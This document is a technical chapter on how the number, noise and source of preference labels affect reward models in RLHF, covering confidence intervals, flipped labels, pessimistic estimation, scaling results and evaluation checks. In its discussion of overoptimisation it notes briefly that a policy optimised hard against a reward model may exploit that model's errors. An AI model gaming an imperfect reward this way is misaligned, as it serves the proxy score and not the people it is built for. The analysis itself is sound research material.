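More labels reduce random error at a rate that a developer can calculate before paying for them, but they do not remove errors that annotators share.

### One pair, many labels

Suppose two responses have a true reward gap g of 1, and n independent annotators label the pair without making errors. Maximum likelihood converts the share of votes into an estimated gap, with a standard error of about

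$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))}}$$

At a gap of 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is 2.26/√n, or about 0.23 after 100 labels and 0.023 after 10,000. Each additional decimal place of precision requires 100 times as many labels. At a gap of 3, the same precision requires more than four times as many labels as at a gap of 1.

The estimator is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true gap as the number of labels grows. It is also asymptotically normal. If many developers each collected a large number n of labels on this pair, their estimates would approximately follow a normal distribution centred on the true gap, with the standard error as its standard deviation.

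Asymptotic normality lets us calculate a confidence interval. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer response A, the estimated gap is log(73/27), or 0.99, and the interval is 0.55 to 1.44. With 7,311 votes out of 10,000, the interval narrows to 0.96 to 1.04. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true gap if the labels are independent and the model is right.

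These formulas are unreliable for small n. With ten labels, there is a 4% chance that all ten favor the better response, in which case the estimated gap is not finite. The estimated gap is also too wide by about 1.2/n on average, but at 100 labels that is only 0.012, negligible next to a standard error of 0.23.

### Many parameters shared by all comparisons

Developers rarely collect 100 labels on one pair. They spread the labels over many pairs and rely on shared parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the d estimated weights are also asymptotically normal, and their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Let $x_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and $g_i$ their reward gap. The standard error of the estimated gap between any two responses whose features differ by z is then about

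$$\sqrt{\frac{z^\top I^{-1} z}{n}}, \qquad I = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(g_i)\,(1-\sigma(g_i))\,x_i x_i^\top$$

For close pairs that resemble the training data, the typical error is 2√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the error is 0.2. The last layer of a language model with 8 billion parameters typically supplies about 4,000 features. A developer who trains only the weights on those features would need about 1.6 million labels for a typical error of 0.1.

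That approximation requires a large n. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that holds for any n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights θ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

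The left side is the typical error in the reward gaps of the pairs that annotators labelled. C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the widest gap the rewards allow. (The printed statement uses half that gap, but the proof uses the full gap.) The rate is again √(d/n), but the bound is loose when gaps are wide. If gaps can reach 3, 1/γ is 22, whereas the standard error for a single pair with that gap is 4.7/√n. When every response has its own reward instead of one computed from shared weights, Σ depends only on the comparison graph.

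Guarantees are much weaker for a neural network learning an unknown function of the text's embedding. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error in its predicted probabilities that shrinks, apart from logarithms, in proportion to $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding and s is larger for smoother rewards. With s = 4 and an embedding of 100 numbers, halving the bound takes about 67 million times as many labels. Reward models learn far faster in practice, presumably because real rewards depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

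OpenAI's annotators ranked several responses at once, and its researchers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this still leads to the right weights, although fitting the whole ranking is more precise. For three responses of equal quality, a ranking provides as much information as about 2.3 independent comparisons, and splitting it into three pairs loses only 4% of that information. But a developer who counts the three pairs as independent labels will calculate confidence intervals that are 13% too narrow.

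### When one label decides the policy

A small error on the labelled pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may choose responses unlike the ones that annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with four responses, each described by two features with true weights −1 and 0.1:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
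| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n labels compare A with B, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining label compares B with C, which differ only in the first feature. C is better, but the annotator picks B with probability 27%. If the annotator picks B, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive and as large as the fit allows. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward then chooses A or B instead of D and loses at least 1 in reward.

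More labels on A and B never correct this mistake, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. The usual penalty on large rewards doesn't help either. With λ = 1, it shrinks the weight on the first feature to 0.40, which is positive, so the policy still chooses A or B.

A pessimistic estimate avoids the problem by scoring a policy at the lowest reward that any set of weights in a confidence region gives it. The rewards of A and B relative to C depend on the first feature, which only one label measures, so they get a large deduction that doesn't shrink as n grows. D differs from C only in the second feature, which almost all the labels measure, so its deduction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With enough labels, the policy avoids A and B.

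In general, the reward that the pessimistic policy loses, compared with the best policy, is at most a constant times the error bound above, multiplied by a coverage number:

$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^*-v)\big\|$$

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the responses that the best policy would choose, and v is a reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. The number is large if the labels give little information about how the best responses differ from the reference. With C as the reference, it is about 1 for D but about √n for A or B. The guarantee requires this number to stay bounded, so annotators must have compared responses like the best ones, but not every kind of bad response. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

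An exact pessimistic calculation isn't practical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty on drift from the starting model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that annotators have seen. It is a crude substitute because it penalises equally large changes by the same amount, whether a million labels support them or only one.

### When some of the labels are wrong

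If annotators make random errors at a known rate and the developer corrects for them, the estimate still approaches the true gap, but more slowly. For a true gap of 1, the increase in labels is somewhat larger than the factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ in the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

| Known flip rate | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.23 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 172 |
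| 20% | 326 |
| 40% | 3,152 |

If the developer ignores the errors, the estimate approaches a different number. In general, when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood settles on the parameters whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones. With a 20% flip rate and a true gap of 1, that best-fitting wrong value is 0.57, so the estimate has a bias of 0.43:

| Labels | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 1 |
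|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.98 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.44 to 0.70 | almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.53 to 0.61 | almost none |

At 100 labels, the bias is already twice the standard error, and more labels only narrow the interval around 0.57. Even with unlimited labels of this kind, the developer's estimate would be about as far from the true value as an estimate from 30 clean labels typically is.

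With very few labels, though, leaving the errors uncorrected can be better. Correction removes the bias but roughly doubles the random error, so for this pair it reduces the total error only after about 65 labels.

A narrow interval is not evidence that the model is right. A more robust formula, the sandwich estimator, uses the variation observed in the labels instead of the variation the model predicts. It can correct the interval's width when many pairs share parameters, but if the model is wrong, the interval stays centred on the same wrong value.

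Besides label errors, the model itself can cause such a bias. In their survey of the Bradley–Terry model, Fang and colleagues point out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine parameters. If three responses form a cycle, each beating the next 70% of the time, and the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair, the model predicts 50% for every pair, no matter how many labels there are.

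### How much reward more labels produce

A developer usually cares more about how much the chatbot's responses improve than about the error in the rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the experiment that later work has followed. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then used each trained reward model either for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of N responses.

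As they optimised harder, the gold reward rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. With k for the square root of this divergence, the gold reward under best-of-N selection closely followed

$$k(\alpha-\beta k)$$

where α and β are fitted constants. This formula reaches its highest value, α²/4β, at k = α/2β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* reports that the similar formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, k(α − β log k), also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

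Random error in the rewards explains only part of this pattern. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of the true rewards, selecting more strongly for high predicted reward would improve responses less than the reward model predicts, but would never make them worse. The fall in gold reward therefore points to errors of some other kind.

With more comparisons, gold rewards were higher and declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve gold reward, while training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. But Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

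Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a share p of all responses would suit any given prompt. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can improve the average reward by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

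The term with M limits how much can be learned from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels provide no information about any other responses. The best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect information about those responses couldn't yield a larger gain.

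The term with K limits how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of N random responses takes a divergence of about log N − 1, and for large N the best one is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. If K is small, the policy can't make full use of the information in the labels. Once K is much larger than the other term, increasing it further doesn't raise the true reward, and the policy may start to exploit errors in the reward model.

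Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy gets close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. For large M and K, the improvement is then about $s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so this improvement and the limit differ by a factor of at most about √2.

The limit therefore rises very slowly with the number of labels. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and K is large, it rises from 3.8 standard deviations at 600 comparisons to 5.2 at 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as many labels. Doubling the limit from its value at 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

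Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log M, but their two formulas are too loose to determine its value. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, one formula corresponds to choosing the best of about 2,000 responses and the other to choosing the best of 1.6 million.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward it achieved at any level of selection.

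They ran the experiment once with noiseless labels and once with choice noise, which changed about a third of the labels. To compare possible growth rates, they fitted a + b·f(M) to ten points, using four choices of f. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. "Reweighting" means raising the probability of responses with a high estimated reward instead of picking the single best one.

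| Reward model and selection | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-N | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 4 billion, reweighting | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 billion, best-of-N | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-N | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. Log M fits slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. With noiseless labels, the difference was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for the smallest. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, √log M is nearly a linear function of log M, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They would separate a little over the next 500-fold increase, to 150 million labels. The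 reward would rise by the same amount as over the first 500-fold increase if it grew with log M, and by 77% of that amount if it grew with √log M.

Because the constant a is free, this also tests the curve's shape and not the limit itself. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the datasets range from two prompts to 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts, and collecting more labels on the same prompts could bring a smaller improvement.

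The proof also gives a much weaker guarantee for noisy labels. When the noise is as large as the spread of rewards, as it roughly is for the noisy labels here, the proof guarantees that misranking responses loses less than one standard deviation of reward only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The evidence that the formula holds under noise therefore comes from the experiment, which used a reward model as the annotator. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

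### Why reward grows more slowly than error shrinks

It may seem odd that 100 times as many labels cut the error in a reward gap to a tenth but barely improve the responses. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward from a random sample. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normal, the chosen response beats the average by these amounts:

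| Standard deviation of the errors | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.83 |
| 0.01 | 2.51 | 3.85 |

Cutting the errors from 1 to 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels and raises the reward of the response chosen from 100 candidates by 0.73. Another 100-fold increase in labels adds only 0.01, because the policy already picks nearly the best response in the sample. Raising the reward further requires a larger sample, and 100 times as many candidates add only about 1.3.

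Zhu and colleagues bound the distance to the best policy, while Aouad and colleagues bound the total improvement over the starting model. The first bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because all responses share the same d weights. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a label on one response carries no information about responses outside its dataset, so the policy can improve only with labels on more responses. Real reward models are somewhere in between, since they generalise imperfectly from one response to another.

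### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

Experiments with a gold reward model have a single, fixed target, but much larger datasets usually combine labels from sources with different standards. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They treated the answer with more net votes as preferred.

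The benefit of more pairs depended on the test. On responses with deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors, the loss of all three models fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. On questions with right answers, the largest model improved steadily on all six tests, while the smallest did not improve steadily on any. The mid-sized model improved slightly on two tests but got worse on others, including a set of very difficult science questions.

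On tests of human or AI preferences, no model improved steadily with more data. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Longer answers win more often on StackExchange, and early in training the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. The reward model was learning not to rely on length, which lowers its score on a test whose annotators favour long answers.

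The results with AI judges fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 256 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, where the judge tends to favour long responses, the best results came after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value conciseness, results kept improving until about 10 million. But even after the preference tests were adjusted for style, more data didn't steadily improve the results, so length and formatting can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test annotators also differ in other preferences. If so, this is the same problem as the gap that settles at 0.57, since more votes bring the model closer to the preferences of the voters rather than those of the people it will serve.

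They also trained the forum-trained models further on smaller preference datasets. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model then predicted votes in a public chatbot arena, with an adjustment for style.

| Further training data | Pairs | Without forum pairs | With forum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

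Adding fifteen million forum pairs improved results by about 2 percentage points with the two smaller datasets and by less than 1 with the largest. Without the forum pairs, results were 3.4 points better with 800,000 pairs than with 7,000, but these datasets also differ in quality and subject.

The source of the labels can matter more than their number. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, it scored 84% on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83%, so narrowing the subject lowered the score much less than switching to either of the other sites.

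*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives further evidence that data quality can matter more than quantity. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept the 26 million that passed their checks. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 pairs from an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, outperformed the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

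The developers also reused rejected pairs by reversing their labels. Adding these to the 26 million raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%. Reversing the labels should help only if most of them were wrong by the benchmarks' standards, so adding the same pairs with their original labels would probably have lowered the scores.

A smaller experiment tested how much care annotators should take. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, and the developers used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average score of 71.0%. The score rose to 71.4% when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 72.1% when they also had notes on the task and the qualities to look for. It reached 74.2% when they also followed the full protocol, which included looking up facts with a search engine and running code. Differences between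 the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance, but the last is too large to explain that way.

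## Checking a fitted model when the test labels are noisy too

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they have kept out of training, and count how often it gives the preferred response the higher reward. If some of the held-out labels are wrong, this figure can be far from the true accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. With a flip rate of 16%, that happens in 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 of cases, or about 77%. In general, if A is the true accuracy and the label errors are independent of the model's own errors, the measured accuracy M is

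$$M = (1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(1-A) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{M-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At this flip rate, a perfect model would score 84%. A true difference of 5 points between two models would shrink to 3.4 points, but their order would stay the same.

Epidemiologists have used a more general version, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers. The separate rates matter because unequal errors can also make a model look too good. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for models with true accuracy below 75%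 and too low for models above that.

The corrected figure depends heavily on ε. A measured accuracy of 77% becomes 84% if the assumed flip rate is 10%, 95% if it is 20%, and an impossible 104% if it is 25%. Even with a sound estimate of ε, the uncertainty is large. If a developer has 1,000 test labels and estimates ε from 200 expert labels, the 95% interval around the corrected 90% runs from about 83% to 97%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² and that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one.

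The 84% ceiling needs no assumption about why annotators disagree. If two annotators agree at a rate $a$, and their labels on a pair are independent, no model can be expected to match a third annotator's labels more than $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$ of the time. For 73% agreement, that is 84%, so a reward model's score of 90% on such labels is suspicious. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of leaked test labels or a badly estimated ceiling rather than superhuman performance. It uses one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and a different group to score the model, so that the same chance votes don't affect both.

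### When the model makes the annotators' mistakes

The correction fails if the model has learned the annotators' errors, which is likely when the training and test labels come from the same pool of people. Let b be the share of comparisons on which the model and the label are both wrong. The measured accuracy is then

$$M = A - \varepsilon + 2b$$

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the annotators. Its b is 1.6%, and it scores 77% on the test. A second model is right only 80% of the time, but it has learned the annotators' preference for confident answers, so its b is 12% and it scores 88%. The worse model therefore scores 11 points higher, and the correction would raise the worse model's estimated accuracy to 106%.

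More held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. Each of the checks below reveals something accuracy misses, and developers can run most of them before paying for expert labels.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines for preference predictions. To compute it, the developer sorts the predictions into bins and averages the difference between the mean prediction and the observed share of wins, weighting each bin by its size. With 1,000 labels spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 3% by chance.

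Overconfidence shows up in a model's calibration but not in its accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% for three models whose accuracies on RewardBench were 70%, 81% and 91%. These errors are for ratings of bad, normal or good, not for predictions about pairs. Histogram binning is a simple way to correct calibration. It groups predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the share of wins observed in its bin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used half of each dataset to recalibrate open preference models this way.

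A reward model can look perfectly calibrated on noisy test labels even when its reward gaps are wrong. Fitting to flipped labels without correcting for the flips shrinks the gaps, but the model's predictions still match test labels with the same flip rate. A model with the right gaps looks overconfident on those labels. At a gap of 3, it predicts 95% agreement, but with a flip rate of 20%, only 77% of the labels agree. Developers who have corrected for flips when fitting the model should therefore also correct the observed shares before comparing them with the predictions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) does this for classifiers and points out that the correction requires only the average noise in each bin, which is much easier to estimate than which labels are wrong.

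### Accuracy by level of agreement

If three annotators labelled each test comparison, the developer can measure accuracy separately on unanimous and split votes. If annotators err independently 16% of the time, a unanimous label is wrong less than 1% of the time, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% should score about 89% on those comparisons. In a two-to-one vote, two opposite votes cancel and the majority label is only as reliable as a single annotator's label, so the same model should score about 77%. The difference should be larger in practice, because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier.

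If accuracy is poor even on unanimous comparisons, random label errors are not the main problem. The model may have too little training data, or the annotators may share a bias that the model doesn't. If accuracy is about as high on comparisons where annotators disagreed as on unanimous ones, the model has probably learned the annotators' habits or seen the test labels during training. Zhang and colleagues also put comparisons that most annotators called a tie in a separate group. Accuracy has no meaning for these comparisons, so the developer should check that the model gives the two responses similar rewards.

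A second labeller can show how much label errors could affect a model's test score. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an AI labeller from a different model family disagreed with the reference labels on 37 of the 1,065 items in a text classification test. The classifier's predictions differed from the reference labels on roughly 40% of those items and 12% of the others. But the 37 items accounted for only 11% of its mistakes, so correcting their labels would barely change its score, unless the two labellers make the same errors.

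### Planted flips

The developer can also reverse a known share of the training labels at random, train again, and check whether the model gives those labels a low probability. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) did this with a variant of DPO that scores each label as correct, flipped or a tie, based on how strongly the model being trained agrees with it. They report that the method can distinguish reversed labels from pairs with only a weak preference either way.

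A perfect result is impossible on real data, because reversing a wrong label makes it right. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, a method that recognised every wrong label would flag only 84% of the planted flips. Outside preference data, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and most of the examples with planted flips had high estimates.

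Deliberately swapping labels also shows how insensitive accuracy is to label noise. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The reward gaps shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. In theory, swapping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies small gaps by 1 − 2ε, so they halve at 25%. The correlation between reward and response length also rose, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. A reward model trained on noise therefore doesn't score responses at random, and a rising correlation with length is a useful warning of noisy labels.

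Random flips are a mild test. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The logistic loss would suggest the opposite, since a label that contradicts a wide gap produces the largest gradient, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Resampling annotators

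Developers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on chance. They draw a new test set from the old one with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this hundreds of times. If they resample only comparisons, they treat every label as if it came from a different person. But an annotator's preference for short answers can affect all the labels they give. If a model's agreement with one person's labels were correlated at only 0.02 between comparisons, 180 labels from that person would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones.

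A better procedure also draws annotators, and keeps all of each annotator's labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared the two approaches on safety and toxicity ratings. They simulated one model that rated like the human raters and another with 30% of its ratings altered, then tested whether the first was measurably more accurate. On 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept track of raters throughout. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the shared raters raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures, including accuracy.

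If resampling annotators changes a result much more than resampling only comparisons, the result depends on who did the labelling. Labels from new people will make it more stable, unlike more labels from the same people.

### A small set of expert labels

Of these checks, only expert labels can show that the model has learned a shared mistake. Suppose experts relabel 200 randomly chosen comparisons and reject the original label on 32 of them. A model that is right 90% of the time and errs independently should agree with the original label on about three of those 32. If it agrees on 20, it has learned the annotators' errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends choosing models by "corrected accuracy" rather than "original accuracy", although developers normally see only original accuracy.

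Two hundred labels are far too few to choose between similar models, though. To have an 80% chance of telling an accuracy of 75% from one of 78% at the usual 5% significance level, using a separate test set for each model, a developer needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.78\times0.22)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

comparisons per model. Testing both models on the same comparisons takes fewer, because only those on which the models disagree matter. If the models disagree on a share D, the formula becomes 7.84 D/0.03². That gives about 870 comparisons if they disagree on 10% and 1,740 if they disagree on 20%.

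These numbers apply to labels without errors. With a flip rate of 16%, models with true accuracies of 75% and 78% would score 67% and 69%, and the number of comparisons needed would rise from 870 to almost 1,900. One expert label is therefore worth about two ordinary ones for this purpose, if the experts make no mistakes.

### How few votes can change a ranking

Confidence intervals show how much a ranking would vary with a new random sample of votes, but not whether it depends on a handful of unusual ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) present a check for this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two neighbouring models, removes the votes that most favour the leader, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to see whether the order changes. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but it avoids false alarms because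 it flags a ranking only when the refit changes the order.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
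| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Each vote recorded a loss to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such votes have the most influence because the fitted model gives them a very low probability.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leaders were almost tied and a small change can reverse a near tie. When Huang and colleagues removed nearly 600 votes (1%) at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. They suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully written questions. But it also had only six models, and wider gaps between them could explain its robustness equally well.

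Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. Changing the group in first place still took only 29 votes, or 0.05%. Any ranking with a cutoff has this limitation, because a small change can move a model just inside the cutoff across it. The check is most useful for choosing which votes to read, and a developer who finds that two votes decide first place should report a tie.

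### Does test accuracy predict a better chatbot?

Developers test reward models to find out which will train the best chatbot, but recent studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts that. The most favourable evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one good response out of four on most questions. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

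The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO. Reward models with very low scores produced worse chatbots, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different language model from the chatbot or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results with PPO.

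The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-16 selection chooses among responses the starting model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the responses during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a benchmark score can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the chatbot produces during training.

Some errors also matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting that an error in scoring a response does little harm if the chatbot rarely produces that response, or if the reward model scores it below the chatbot's current average. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because training might otherwise get stuck on it. They then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between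 a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. Ignoring the harmless errors usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8.

In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges had similar accuracies on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%, but the chatbot trained with the first kept improving while the one trained with the second got much worse. The reward rose in both cases. The second judge had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first. On three benchmarks, the judges' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the chatbots trained with them. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the reasons for it were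 also sound. These figures come from a handful of judges, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons, and another AI model assessed which reasons were sound. The accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also all between 73% and 76%, and a low correlation is unsurprising over such a narrow range.

Some benchmarks also predict training results better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained chatbots with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the chatbots' results, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%.

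A developer should use accuracy to rule out bad reward models, then compare the rest on responses from the chatbot being trained. The reward model's own scores can't replace this comparison. When Wu swapped half of the training labels, choosing the best of 64 responses brought no improvement as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels, but the corrupted model's scores still rose with every increase in the number of candidates.

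### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good models all score just below the ceiling | Noisy test labels | Expert test labels |
| Accuracy is above the ceiling | Leaked test labels or shared errors | Test labels from a separate pool of annotators |
| Accuracy is low even on unanimous comparisons | Too little training data, or a bias that annotators share | More comparisons, after an expert check of some unanimous ones |
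| Predictions are more extreme than the votes | Majority labels or overlong training | Separate or soft labels, earlier stopping, histogram binning |
| Many labels contradict very easy comparisons | Random label errors | Mixture loss, with ε estimated from those comparisons |
| Reward gaps keep growing during training | Sparse or disconnected comparisons | A penalty on large rewards, better-connected pairs |
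| The model gives planted flips a high probability | Memorised labels | Fewer passes over the data, a symmetric loss |
| Results change when annotators are resampled | Unreliable annotators or different preferences | Repeated questions, then Crowd-BT or BoRaEM for unreliable annotators and EM-DPO for different preferences |
| A few votes decide the ranking | A near tie | A reported tie, or more comparisons between the leaders |
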